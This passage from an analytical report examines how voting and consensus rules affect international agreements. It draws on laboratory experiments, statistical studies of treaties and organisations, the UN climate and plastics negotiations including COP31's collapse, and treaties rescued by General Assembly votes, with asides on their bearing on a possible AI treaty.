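Sometimes the members of a group want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. Governments might all want to prevent AI accidents, for instance, but be unsure whether a proposed limit would help. A good voting rule would then pool what each member knows.

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, compared voting rules using 864 students in Bonn, in groups of nine. A computer secretly chose a red or a blue jar, and each student saw one ball from it. The group then voted on the jar's colour, without discussion, and everyone earned more if the group got it right. Red stood for the status quo. Under unanimity, the group chose blue only if all nine voted blue, so a student with slight doubts could either hide them or block the decision. A second rule, majority with a veto, let students express doubt without blocking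 the decision. They could vote blue, vote red or veto blue, and blue won if it had a majority and nobody vetoed it.

In one version, 70 percent of the balls in each jar matched the jar's colour, so red and blue balls were equally good evidence. In the other, only one in a hundred balls in the blue jar was red, so a red ball was strong evidence for the red jar. The table gives the share of wrong decisions.

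| Rule | Both colours equally informative | Red ball is strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority with a veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| Majority with a veto, relabelled | 36.3% | 15.7% |

Majority with a veto was the only rule that did well in both versions. It did slightly worse than unanimity in the second, but the difference was not statistically significant. Simple majority did badly in the second version because one student with strong evidence could not stop the other eight.

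The last row, the strangest result, comes from the same rule with different names on the buttons. Students could vote blue, abstain or vote red, but an abstention now counted as an ordinary vote against blue and a red vote was a veto. In the first version, mistakes nearly tripled. Of the students who saw a red ball, 28 percent now blocked the decision, compared with 2 percent under the original labels. Many of them apparently pressed the button that matched their ball.

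Consensus already lets a state record doubts without objecting, so it has some of the advantages of a separate veto. The relabelling result suggests that this works only if delegates clearly distinguish voicing doubt from blocking. The students had no conflicting interests, so these findings don't show how to deal with a state that understands the text and doesn't want it.

### Commitments that bind only those who join

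Experiments that more closely resemble treaty negotiations use a public-goods game. Each player has some money and can keep it or put it into a common project that benefits everyone. Players face the same temptation to free-ride as in Barrett's example.

In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021), groups of four negotiated before playing such a game. The players had different amounts of money and different costs and benefits. Each player first decided whether to join the negotiation, and anyone who stayed out was free to contribute nothing.

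Schmidt and Ockenfels compared three things participants could negotiate. Under separate pledges, as in the Paris climate agreement, each participant set only its own contribution. Under a tailored package, like the one governments tried to agree on for the Kyoto Protocol, participants had to agree unanimously on a contribution for each of them. Under a common minimum, each participant proposed one level for everybody, and the lowest proposal became binding on all of them.

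The table gives results for the 212 players whose commitments were enforceable. Commitments and contributions are averages over all players, including those who stayed out, expressed as a percentage of the level that was best for the group.

| What participants negotiated | Took part | Commitment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pledges | 83% | 40% | 45% |
| Tailored package | 88% | 33% | 48% |
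| Common minimum | 82% | 73% | 83% |

The tailored package required unanimity, which was hard to reach because there were many possible lists and each player preferred one that required more from the others. Only 43 percent of these negotiations ended in agreement, though those that did reached 87 percent of the best level.

The common minimum succeeded even though, as in Underdal's law, the least ambitious participant set the level for everyone. It gave players little to gain by asking for less, because whoever made the lowest proposal could raise everyone's contribution by raising it, and nobody could be bound to more than they had proposed. With at least three participants, a selfish player did best by proposing the full amount. The format therefore removes the reason to understate one's maximum, which was the drawback of letting each state accept its own limit. It doesn't help when a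 participant really wants a low level. This experiment had no such participant once enough players joined, but a frontier AI negotiation very likely would.

Participation is the other weak point. Staying out was profitable, as in Barrett's model, yet 82 percent of players joined. Schmidt and Ockenfels note that other experiments have produced conflicting results on how willing people are to join such coalitions. Even at that rate, all four players would join less than half the time if they decided independently, which is not often enough for a treaty that needs every critical state.

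Some experiments remove the option of staying out. In *Acceptance or rejection of welfare migration*, the researchers used the members' proposals to set one contribution level that bound the whole group. The average level was almost always above 80 percent of the maximum, whereas average contributions in ordinary voluntary games do not exceed 50 percent. States could copy this only by first agreeing to be bound by later votes, as the parties to the ozone treaty did.

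Schmidt and Ockenfels also ran sessions in which players could break their commitments, which is closer to the position of sovereign states. The common minimum still did better than the two alternatives, even though standard theory predicts that without enforcement nobody would contribute under any format. However, the common minimum also gained the most from enforcement.

In all of these experiments, the person who agreed to a deal also paid for it, and no parliament had to ratify it. Ratification could be a particular problem for the common minimum. Setting the same minimum for every country is easy to negotiate, but it ignores differences in cost, so a legislature may reject a minimum that its government accepted at a conference.

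## Statistical studies of treaties and international organisations

Statistical studies cover real governments, which choose their own voting rules, whereas experimenters can assign a rule but only to volunteers. Most of these statistical studies deal with standing organisations, which leave long records of decisions, or with treaties that states have already concluded, so their evidence on treaty conferences is indirect.

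### How states choose a rule

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the original decision rules for ordinary business in the highest bodies of 266 intergovernmental organisations set up between 1944 and 2005. About 44 percent chose majority voting, 18 percent chose weighted voting, and 35 percent let any member block a decision, a category that combines unanimity and consensus. The data exclude later reforms and special rules for amendments. Half of the organisations had fewer than ten founding members, so they are a rather poor guide to a conference of 190 states.

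According to Forethought's summary, small organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to give every member a veto, and the founders' level of democracy made no significant difference. This fits Buchanan and Tullock's trade-off, because vetoes cause less delay when few states hold them and being outvoted does more harm when the subject is security. A state that the others need can also insist on a veto. Australia, the only developed country among the founders of an association of bauxite producers, wanted unanimity, and the others agreed in order to keep it in.

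Other datasets also connect the decision rule to the kind of organisation. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, argue that states' willingness to give up the veto depends on how many members an organisation has and the range of policy it covers. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, find that the mix of democracies and autocracies among the members is related to design only in general-purpose organisations.

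### Why simple comparisons mislead

If states choose a decision rule to suit the problem, the problem may explain results that seem to come from the rule. Suppose states hold 200 negotiations, half of them easy and half hard. Easy ones succeed 80 percent of the time and hard ones 20 percent, whatever the rule. States use voting for 80 of the easy negotiations and 20 of the hard ones, and consensus for the rest. Voting then succeeds 68 percent of the time and consensus 32 percent. A researcher who compared the two rates would conclude that voting more than doubles the chance of success, although the rule has no effect.

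The bias can also run the other way, because states sometimes vote only after consensus has failed, as they did with the nuclear test ban. In a sample with many such cases, the votes would mostly be on the most divisive subjects, which would make voting look worse than it is. Without knowing how states chose between consensus and voting, one cannot tell in which direction a simple comparison is biased.

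Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) surveyed people who work at international organisations about how well their organisations perform. According to Forethought's summary of the results, consensus rules were associated with lower ratings for solving problems, while regional membership, an independent secretariat and a habit of real deliberation were associated with higher ones. Consensus was also not among the features linked to greater legitimacy, though its defenders often claim that advantage for it. The respondents know their organisations well, but they may blame the consensus rule for disagreements that would have been just as bitter under another rule. Their ratings also record opinions about problem-solving, which may differ from how well the organisations actually solve problems.

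Researchers can reduce the bias by controlling for the difficulty of the subject, if they can measure it, or by comparing one organisation before and after a reform. They can also look for an instrument, something that changed the decision rule but could not have affected the outcome in any other way, though good instruments are rare in this field.

### Majority voting and the number of decisions

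In *Decision-making in international organizations*, Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021) made the most careful attempt to compare each organisation with itself over time. In a random sample of 30 organisations, half global and half regional, they counted the decisions each one's main body took every year from 1980 to 2011. They also scored each organisation from 0 to 1 on how far its members had replaced the national veto with majority voting.

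Sommerer and colleagues measured growth in each organisation's output rather than comparing raw counts, because the European Union takes several hundred decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen. One index compares each year's output with the previous three years, and another compares it with the organisation's whole earlier record. On both, 1 means no change. Their statistical model also gives each organisation its own baseline, which removes any lasting differences between, for example, a whaling body and a trade body.

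More majority voting was associated with more decisions in the long run. An increase in the majority-voting score from 0.12 to 0.37, the distance between the lower and upper quarters of the sample, was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the long-run index. When the Lisbon Treaty of 2009 extended majority voting in the EU, the EU's score rose from 0.22 to 0.27. Its long-run index rose by 0.04, or about 120 decisions, between 2010 and 2011.

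Extending voting had no significant short-run effect on average. Organisations that already voted a good deal, such as the African Union in 2004, gained quickly when they extended it. In those that had relied on consensus, such as the Arab Maghreb Union in 1991, the estimated short-run effect was negative. Perhaps members need time to get used to outvoting one another, though the study does not test this.

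The results of giving campaigners, companies and scientists more access to organisations' meetings also depended on the voting rule. A large increase in access was associated with a fall of 0.17 in the long-run index where any state could block a decision, and a rise of 0.24 where majority voting was most extensive. Sommerer and colleagues' explanation is that outsiders bring useful information and support, but a single state with a veto can cancel their contribution.

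This design deals with selection better than the survey does, because an organisation's subject matter stays the same and so cannot explain changes in its output. The timing of reforms is still a problem, because governments whose views have moved closer together may both give up their vetoes and find more to agree on, in which case the reform did not cause the extra decisions. Sommerer and colleagues control for how similarly members vote in the UN General Assembly, which is a sensible but crude measure of shared views. More than two thirds of the reforms in the data also changed at least two of voting rules, outside access and the powers of independent bodies, so it is hard to attribute the result to any one change.

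The study counts decisions without weighing them, which is a larger limitation for judging ambition. A resolution that repeats last year's wording counts as much as one that closes a fishery. Sommerer and colleagues accept that an organisation might pass more decisions just to look busy, or fewer because each one does more. They think growing output usually reflects smoother decision-making, and cite the UN Security Council, which became more productive in the 1990s as the great powers vetoed fewer proposals. That is reasonable evidence about speed, but a count of agreements cannot test Underdal's law, which predicts that a veto makes agreements weaker.

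### Consensus where a vote is possible

Many organisations whose rules allow voting seldom vote. In *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, Gould (2016) coded the rules of 219 organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in the use of consensus, which Gould interprets as a move towards greater opacity. Sommerer and colleagues report that majority voting has also spread. The two findings are compatible because an organisation can seek consensus first and vote if that fails.

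The best-documented case is the Council of the European Union, where national ministers pass laws. Between 1994 and 2006, a proposal in most policy areas needed 71 to 74 percent of the weighted votes to pass. Yet *Coalition Building and Consensus in the Council of the European Union* (Häge 2012) reports that ministers adopted an average of 82 percent of each year's laws with no votes against and no abstentions.

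Scholars had offered several explanations for consensus among EU ministers. The European Commission, which drafts the proposals, might put forward only those likely to pass. Ministers might avoid outvoting a colleague whose government would then delay carrying out the law. They might trade support across issues, or they might be used to compromising. Häge objects that if any of these explanations were right, consensus should have become rarer when the EU grew from 15 members to 25 in 2004, and it did not.

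Häge explains consensus as a side effect of ministers looking for enough allies to block a decision. In a computer simulation, each state starts at a random position on two issues. If its group is too small to block, it joins the nearest group that is at least as large as its own. The simulation stops when one group can win a vote alone, or when every state belongs to a group that can block. In the second case nothing can pass unless all the groups agree, so Häge counts it as consensus.

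With 25 equal members and a threshold of 72 percent, a proposal needs 18 votes to pass, and 8 votes can block it. In a typical run, the states ended up in one group of 13 and another of 12. Neither group could win without votes from the other, and no state was left alone to be outvoted.

| Member states | Laws adopted by consensus | Häge's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (1994 only) | 75% | 89% |
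| 15 | 82% | 85% |
| 25 | 86% | 85% |

Häge calculates that the simulation removes 95 percent of the prediction error compared with a coin toss, but guessing 80 percent for every year would have done about as well. The simulated rate also barely changes between 15 and 25 members, which is more impressive because Häge did not build that into the model.

In 2004, for example, governments disagreed about whether to ban cadmium, a toxic metal, in batteries and how many used batteries countries should have to collect. Over four weeks, their scattered positions merged into three main groups with 91, 104 and 117 votes, each enough to block a decision, which took 90. The ministers then compromised on a collection target of 45 percent, between the 40 and 60 percent that the two sides had wanted, and exempted cordless power tools from the cadmium ban, subject to a review after four years. Four countries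 still abstained, so the decision was not a consensus by Häge's definition.

Blake and Payton describe a less friendly way of reaching consensus, in which states that know they would lose a vote may see no point in forcing one. At the International Monetary Fund, consensus on the executive board means that the directors in favour hold enough votes to win. The majority then gets roughly what it wanted, whereas in Häge's account the minority shapes the text. The official record looks the same in both cases, but the texts could differ greatly in ambition.

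The voting rule affects negotiations even when nobody votes. At a conference of 190 states with a two-thirds rule, an objector needs 63 allies to block a text. Häge's simulations, which go up to 30 members, suggest that most agreements would still include everyone, because the typical winning coalition includes all members once the threshold reaches about 65 to 70 percent. Consensus becomes less common at lower thresholds, where blocking takes more states. Häge forecast that the share of EU laws adopted by consensus would fall from 88 to 63 percent when the main threshold dropped from 74 to 65 percent in 2014.

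The comparison with a treaty conference is limited because Council votes bind the governments that lose them, which gives those governments a strong reason to bargain before the vote. The Council also starts from proposals that the Commission expects to succeed, and it eventually adopts 90 to 95 percent of them. Häge's model therefore assumes that blocking groups will find a compromise, but at a conference on AI limits they might prefer no treaty.

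### Do demanding treaties attract fewer members?

Bernauer and colleagues tested whether depth deters states from joining treaties, using 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country. They recorded which features each text contained and how many states had ratified it by 2006, allowing for how long it had been open. The table gives the difference each feature made, with the others held constant.

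| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | not significant |
| Enforcement | not significant |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Assistance for all parties | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |

Targets seem to deter states from joining a treaty, while monitoring and enforcement do not. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators do not always have to weaken a treaty to attract members, particularly if they offer help with the costs. The Montreal Protocol combined targets, monitoring and enforcement with aid for developing countries, and had 164 ratifications.

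Some of these results are less solid than they look. Each feature is recorded only as present or absent, so a token enforcement clause counts the same as a serious one. Bernauer and colleagues concede that states may ignore such clauses because they are too weak. The estimated effect of targets also depends on which other features are in the calculation. In an earlier version of the study, which included more features, Bernauer and colleagues estimated it at −13 percent, and the result was not statistically significant.

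The figure for aid to developing countries surely overstates the effect of that aid. Negotiators include it mainly when they want developing countries to join, and a treaty written for the whole world will get more ratifications than one that interests only a few dozen shipping nations. Selection probably hides some of the effect of targets, because negotiators who fear losing members weaken the targets before the treaty is concluded. The data also exclude subjects on which states could not reach any agreement.

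Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that if negotiators had tailored every treaty to suit everyone, the number of ratifications would hardly vary, whereas it ranges from 1 to 180. They also found similar results for rich and poor countries, large and small ones, and democracies and autocracies. These checks make it less likely that a few powerful states account for the findings, but they cannot show how many ratifications the same treaty would have attracted with a different design. That would take a separate instrumental variable for each of eight design features, which the researchers considered impossible to find.

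The study also covers voting, but only the rule that parties use in the treaty's own governing body after it is in force. In the published version, unanimity made no significant difference to ratification, even though it gives each party a veto. In the earlier version, treaties with majority voting had 48.5 percent more ratifications than treaties with neither rule, but the result was only weakly significant and disappeared when the researchers left out protocols. This is too little evidence to conclude that majority voting attracts members, but there is no sign in the data that it deters many states, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants an AI treaty whose limits parties can tighten by vote.

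A high number of ratifications can also hide the absence of a critical state. The Kyoto Protocol had 109 ratifications, far more than the 64 the statistical model predicted, but the United States had not ratified it.

### Signing is easier than ratifying

The American government did sign the Kyoto Protocol. In *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, Elsig and Milewicz examined why states sign, using 52 treaties open to all countries and concluded between 1990 and 2005. They expected that diplomats who help write a treaty become attached to it and to the colleagues they traded concessions with, and then urge their governments to sign.

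They first measured participation by the size of each country's mission to the UN in New York. Each extra diplomat was associated with a 0.8 to 1.9 percent higher chance of signing in a given year, but with no significant difference in ratification. They then studied 13 prominent treaties for which they could find lists of the delegates at the talks. Each additional delegate was associated with a 1.5 to 5.3 percent higher chance of signing. An apparent effect on ratification disappeared once they controlled for differences such as wealth and democracy.

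Governments that already want a treaty may both send larger delegations and sign sooner, so enthusiasm may partly explain the link between the two. Elsig and Milewicz show that delegation size had little to do with a country's power or wealth, which rules out one version of this objection. If enthusiasm explained the link, governments with larger delegations should also have ratified sooner. They did not, although parliaments may have delayed them.

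Elsig and Milewicz assume that most of these negotiations ran by consensus, which encourages every delegate to propose wording because the others cannot safely ignore it. If they are right, consensus may help to win signatures. Their data cannot confirm this because they include no comparison between consensus and other rules. More signatures would not necessarily bring a treaty into force sooner, either. In the three months after the attacks of September 2001, the number of states that had signed the UN convention against financing terrorism rose from 42 to 131, but many of them were slow to ratify it.

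## Talks held under consensus: climate change and plastics

The UN talks on climate change and on plastic pollution both started with draft rules that allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. In both, a group of states that included major oil producers opposed the voting rule early on, and delegates have never used it to settle a question of substance. The climate talks have run by consensus for more than thirty years, but nobody can observe what the same governments would have agreed to if a vote had been available.

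### How the climate talks came to have no voting rule

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. Its members meet almost every year in a Conference of the Parties, or COP. The convention required the first COP, held in Berlin in 1995, to adopt rules of procedure by consensus. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) traces how this routine task led to a deadlock that continues today.

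The secretariat's Draft Rule 42 required delegates to seek consensus but allowed a two-thirds vote if they failed, as most other environmental treaties do. Members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, insisted that the COP decide matters of substance only by consensus. They had good reason to oppose voting, because small island states and Germany had already proposed protocols with binding emission targets, and one might have passed with a two-thirds majority. American lobbyists with links to the fossil fuel industry advised the OPEC delegates so openly, passing them notes during meetings, that the chair banned anyone without a government badge from the floor.

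The oil exporters had some help from rich countries. The United States and France, among others, wanted consensus for decisions about money because developing countries could easily outvote the donors. Many delegations were willing to accept a double majority of donors and recipients for these decisions, but the United States and some EU countries refused. OPEC then proposed deciding everything, including money, by a three-quarters vote, which the donors were certain to reject.

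Delegates have applied the draft rules at every COP since without formally adopting them, but they leave out Rule 42, which covers voting. An ordinary treaty conference can adopt a text by a two-thirds vote unless two-thirds of the states vote to require consensus. In the climate talks, states must agree by consensus before they can use two-thirds votes, so any state that benefits from having no voting rule can block one.

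A few kinds of decision do allow voting. A three-quarters majority can amend the convention, the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement, and a simple majority can settle a challenge to a chair's ruling on a point of order. But delegates avoid even these votes. In 1995 they chose Bonn as the secretariat's home through three rounds of what was plainly a secret ballot, which the chair called an "informal confidential survey". When a chair called for a show of hands on a procedural point in 2013, most delegations seem to have abstained, probably because many did not know what to do.

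### What a chair can do about an objection

The climate talks have no agreed definition of consensus. A 2017 UN handbook for chairs describes it as the absence of stated objections, which gives every state a veto. Others argue that this turns consensus into unanimity. They think a chair can declare consensus when nearly all states agree, leaving the rest to stand aside and record their reservations.

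Chairs have acted on both views. At Copenhagen in 2009, six countries openly opposed the Copenhagen Accord, a political deal that a smaller group of leaders had negotiated, and the conference did not adopt it. A year later in Cancún, only Bolivia objected to a set of decisions that included much of the accord's content. The president, Patricia Espinosa of Mexico, overruled Bolivia, saying that "consensus does not mean unanimity". At Doha in 2012, Russia, supported by Belarus and Ukraine, asked for the floor to object to an amendment extending the Kyoto Protocol. The Qatari president ignored the request and declared the amendment adopted.

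The table adds several other cases from Depledge's account, and the most recent one.

| Meeting | Text | Who objected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1992 | Climate convention | Some OPEC members and Malaysia | Adopted |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Copenhagen Accord | Six countries | Not adopted |
| Cancún, 2010 | Cancún Agreements | Bolivia | Adopted |
| Doha, 2012 | Extension of the Kyoto Protocol | Russia, Belarus and Ukraine | Adopted |
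| Paris, 2015 | Paris Agreement | Nicaragua asked to speak | Adopted |
| Katowice, 2018 | Words welcoming a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming | Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States | Blocked |
| Antalya, 2026 | Antalya Pact | The EU, the UK, Panama and others | Not adopted |

Three objectors lost at Doha and three won at Katowice, so the number of objectors does not explain these results. Power does not fully explain them either, because Russia was on the losing side at Doha. But Russia had already declined to take on a new target under the Kyoto Protocol, so the extension could go ahead without it. A chair also needs support from other delegations to overrule an objection. If Bolivia had challenged the ruling in Cancún and the challenge had been decided by simple majority, Bolivia would almost certainly have lost, whereas a chair who overruled a large bloc might lose such a vote.

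Overruling a state can disrupt later talks. In 2013 Russia demanded a full review of how the climate talks take decisions, and one of the COP's two permanent preparatory bodies lost an entire session to the dispute over whether to put this on the agenda. Even after adoption at Doha, the extension still needed acceptance by three quarters of the protocol's parties, and it did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period its targets covered.

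Depledge thinks the vague meaning of consensus causes more uncertainty and procedural disputes than a voting rule would. A chair's discretion is a poor substitute for a vote because delegations cannot plan around it. An objector has to look for allies under a voting rule, but a state that is unsure whether it has a veto has reason to hold out and see if its objection blocks the decision.

### The collapse in Antalya

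COP31 opened in Antalya, Turkey, on 9 November 2026. Turkey presided, and Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, led the negotiations. They wanted a "cover decision", an overall political statement called the Antalya Pact. The main dispute was whether it would mention the transition away from fossil fuels that governments had called for at Dubai in 2023. According to *The COP We Need #7*, a campaigner's account of the aftermath (Goodfellow, 2026), Bowen later said that the EU and others insisted on including the reference, while Saudi Arabia insisted on removing it.

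The first version of the deal left out fossil fuels. A last-minute revision added a veiled reference to phasing them out and a call to expand carbon capture, which the fossil fuel industry favours (The New Indian Express, *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31*, 2026). The revision satisfied neither the EU nor many of the countries most exposed to climate change. According to *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026), Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu, Belize, the EU, the UK and Norway objected.

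On 22 November, two days after COP31 was due to end, its president, Murat Kurum, told delegates that some parties objected and that the decisions "have not been adopted" (Xinhua, *Extended COP31 concludes in Türkiye without overarching deal*, 2026). Hobson, Jackson and Erkoyun noted in their Reuters report, *COP31 climate talks collapse as EU and others reject deal* (2026), that the last UN climate talks that failed to get a deal adopted by all were in Copenhagen. Kurum did not try to overrule the objectors, who included all 27 EU member states and would have been hard to describe as isolated.

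Consensus therefore gave both sides a veto. The producers could keep words out of the draft, because a text that included those words would fail, and the more ambitious states could reject the text that remained. Panama threatened to use its veto three days before the collapse. Carbon Brief's *Panama will ‘formally object to’ COP31 outcome* (2026) reports that Panama warned it would object to any outcome that failed to meet eight demands, including a cap on oil production and simple-majority decisions when consensus fails.

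The conference still adopted many other decisions, because delegates took them one by one instead of tying them to the pact. In the official statement *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, Stiell (2026), the head of the UN climate secretariat, lists progress on adaptation, climate finance and help for workers affected by the move to clean energy. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) rates some of these results as fairly limited or procedural. Delegates failed to agree on the work programme for cutting emissions and on guidance for national climate pledges, the items most relevant to depth.

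### Who would have won a vote?

It is far from clear that voting would have produced a stronger text in Antalya. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for the failure and say that many developing countries were willing to accept the pact despite its faults. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that often criticises rich countries' positions, and rely partly on unnamed negotiators. By their account, the EU claimed that 130 countries wanted the pact to include a roadmap for leaving fossil fuels, while groups that together represent more than 100 developing countries did not support including one.

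The convention has 197 member states, not counting the EU itself, so a two-thirds majority would be 132 votes if all of them voted. Even on the EU's figure, the roadmap would have fallen just short, though it could have passed if some states had abstained. The text without fossil fuels would have been more likely to pass, since the EU's members and the six other objectors named above had 33 votes, half of the 66 needed to block it. Panama rejected that text but also demanded a simple majority rule, under which 99 votes would have been enough to adopt it.

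These totals treat each negotiating group as if its members all agreed, which they did not. If Bowen had needed 132 votes instead of everyone's acquiescence, he would also have written a different draft, and he could have ignored the Saudi objection. The states that most want voting assume they would be in the majority, but in Antalya they may not have been. The veto let these states refuse a shallow text, much as unanimity let members of laboratory groups hold out for a larger sum. In Antalya, though, nobody knew whether a better offer would follow.

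### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is the best evidence supporters of consensus have. Nearly every state has joined it, and it entered into force in under eleven months, compared with more than seven years for the Kyoto Protocol. Its members include the large developing economies that had no targets under Kyoto.

Governments achieved this by letting each country choose its own target. The agreement requires a party to submit a pledge and update it every five years, but not to meet it. A reluctant government can easily accept such a treaty because it requires little that the government has not already decided to do. Consensus was only one reason for this design. American negotiators also wanted to avoid binding targets that the Senate would probably have rejected, and a vote at the conference would not have changed the Senate's position.

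It is hard to say how much difference the agreement has made. Stiell puts the world on course for about 2.6°C of warming if governments carry out all current pledges, and for well over 4°C without UN climate cooperation. That would be a large effect for a treaty with voluntary targets. But the comparison attributes the whole difference to diplomacy, although solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper, and it assumes that governments keep their promises. Even if they do, warming would exceed the agreement's limit of well below 2°C. In Schmidt and Ockenfels' experiment, too, separate pledges did better than nothing but much worse than a common minimum.

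A treaty that starts with wide membership can still lose a critical state. The United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice. Binding targets are sometimes possible under consensus. Negotiators adopted them in the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 without a voting rule, but they managed it by setting targets only for industrialised countries, and the largest of these, the United States, never ratified the protocol.

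### Plastics: a dispute over voting, then over production

In 2022 the UN Environment Assembly, which brings together the world's environment ministers, called for a treaty on plastic pollution and gave negotiators two years. They began with draft rules much like those the climate secretariat had written in the 1990s. Draft Rule 38 allowed delegates to decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote once they had exhausted all efforts at consensus.

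At the second session, in Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China, India and several others contested the voting provision, and the argument took up about two of the five days. Delegates ended it by recording that they disagreed and would recall the disagreement if anyone tried to call a vote before they had formally adopted the rules. The draft rules therefore still provide for voting, but a delegation that asks for a vote can expect to first face a dispute over whether it is allowed.

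The substantive dispute is over whether to limit plastic production. Many countries want limits, while oil producers would rather deal with waste. Sessions in Busan in 2024 and Geneva in 2025 failed to produce a treaty (Jendrischik 2026, *Plastikabkommen*). Governments elected a new chair, Julio Cordano of Chile, in February 2026, and planned an informal meeting in Nairobi for the summer (Jennifer D. 2026, *Traité plastique*). By October, Cordano thought the next full session might succeed (CNA 2026, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*).

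Cordano has since circulated a guide for that session, due to open in Nairobi in March 2027. It offers wording that would exclude either plastic production or production levels from the treaty's scope. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports that about 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of production, and that the United States and Saudi Arabia oppose any limit. Environmental groups accuse Cordano of siding with the opponents of limits. Cordano replies that everybody has to be able to accept the treaty in the end. A chair working under consensus does need text that every country can accept, which might move the text towards the producers' position.

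But weakening the plastics treaty may not be enough to get agreement. The EU has said it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste, so the talks could end the same way as COP31.

Limits on plastic production have a better chance of winning a vote than the fossil fuel roadmap had in Antalya. Abstentions do not count, so 100 votes in favour would make a two-thirds majority if no more than 50 states voted against. If the limits were adopted, production could move to states that did not ratify the treaty, unless the parties also restricted imports from them. The treaty might still be well worth having for a government that mainly wants to reduce the plastic in its own rivers.

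### Should a majority be able to decide?

Luke Kemp argued for majority voting in the climate talks in 2014 and 2015, based on comparisons with other international bodies. Depledge's history supports part of his case. Delegates have dropped, weakened or postponed countless decisions because of a handful of objections, and even a seven-eighths majority, an option that negotiators listed in 1996, would be easier to reach than consensus. Most other environmental treaties allow a vote as a last resort, so governments are able to accept one. But voting may not work as well for the climate, because governments may have accepted it more readily where they had less at stake.

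Defenders of consensus reply that major emitters would not carry out a decision they had voted against. This objection is strong for binding emission cuts, because a majority cannot make an outvoted government close its coal plants. Maggi and Morelli's model also supports it, since a government that depends on oil exports would probably expect to keep losing votes on oil.

The objection has less force for much of what COPs now do. Depledge argues that, with the Paris Agreement and its rules in place, their role is shifting towards sending political signals to governments and investors about the direction of policy. A statement that the world should move away from fossil fuels does not depend on Saudi Arabia to implement it the way a Saudi emissions target would. A signal would be less persuasive if several major producers had voted against it than if it were unanimous, but its wording could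 also be much stronger.

Procedure may be a bigger obstacle to reform than disagreement over its merits. In a 2025 report, ENSURED, a European research project on global governance, judged reform unlikely because it would also require consensus. To get around this, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed an amendment in 2011 adding a voting rule to the convention, which a three-quarters majority could adopt. But three quarters of the parties would then have to ratify the amendment, and the conference could end up with some members who had accepted voting and others who had not. The proposal never won enough support, and delegates have not discussed it since 2018.

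Countries left the voting rule aside again in Antalya, though they discussed voting. According to a conference bulletin quoted in *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026), Tuvalu, supported by Monaco, wanted a working group to consider the options for voting during consultations on 12 November. A group of countries including Mexico and Switzerland called for adopting the draft rules with the voting rule included. The Arab Group answered that consensus was the only way forward. Chatterjee and Kung report that countries then failed to reach consensus on the agenda item on decision-making, so it passed automatically to the next COP.

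Calls for change grew louder after the COP31 talks collapsed, and independent experts quoted in *UN Climate Chief Says Global Talks Need a Reset* (Berwyn, 2026) want new voting rules. In his plan of 3 December, Stiell instead promises better coordination between successive COPs, more diplomacy during the year and a stronger advisory role for the secretariat. The plan does not drop consensus, as The Straits Times pointed out in *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026), although Stiell offered to support further changes that the parties agree on.

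Some governments are working around the consensus rule by making pledges outside the formal talks. At Antalya, about 80 countries endorsed a global target of getting 35 percent of final energy from electricity by 2035. The proposed pact also contained an electrification goal, but none of the text was adopted, The New Indian Express reported. Countries that did not join the separate pledge could not block it, but it places no duties on them.

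## Treaties and rules adopted by vote, and who complied

Unlike delegates in the climate and plastics talks, negotiators elsewhere have voted on questions of substance, and twice they voted on a text that had just failed to reach consensus. These two cases are the closest thing to a natural experiment on decision rules, because the rule changed while the text and the governments stayed the same.

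### Two texts rescued by a vote

The Conference on Disarmament began negotiating the nuclear test ban in January 1994. By August 1996 it had a text that almost every member accepted, but India blocked the Conference from adopting it or even forwarding it to the General Assembly, so Australia submitted it there itself (UN Information Service, 1996). The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September, three weeks after India's final refusal, with 158 votes in favour, 3 against (India, Bhutan and Libya), 5 abstentions and 19 members not voting (UN General Assembly, *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty*, 1996).

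Even some supporters disliked the method. According to Disarmament Awareness Day's *The application of consensus in multilateral disarmament processes*, Russia complained that it departed from established practice and accepted it only because the situation was exceptional. Australia agreed that it should not set a precedent.

Seventeen years later, supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, did the same thing. The treaty had failed under consensus in July 2012, when the United States and others asked for more time, and again on 28 March 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Five days later the General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with the same three states voting against and 23 abstaining.

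Voting therefore ended one deadlock in three weeks and the other in five days. The two cases are much weaker evidence of how voting affects what a treaty demands of states, because delegates had written both texts while every state had a veto, and the Assembly voted on them unchanged. The Arms Trade Treaty, for example, forbids a sale if the exporting government knows that the weapons would be used for genocide, but it leaves exporters to weigh most other risks. A conference that expected to vote might have written a stricter treaty, but it might also have lost some of the exporters it most needed.

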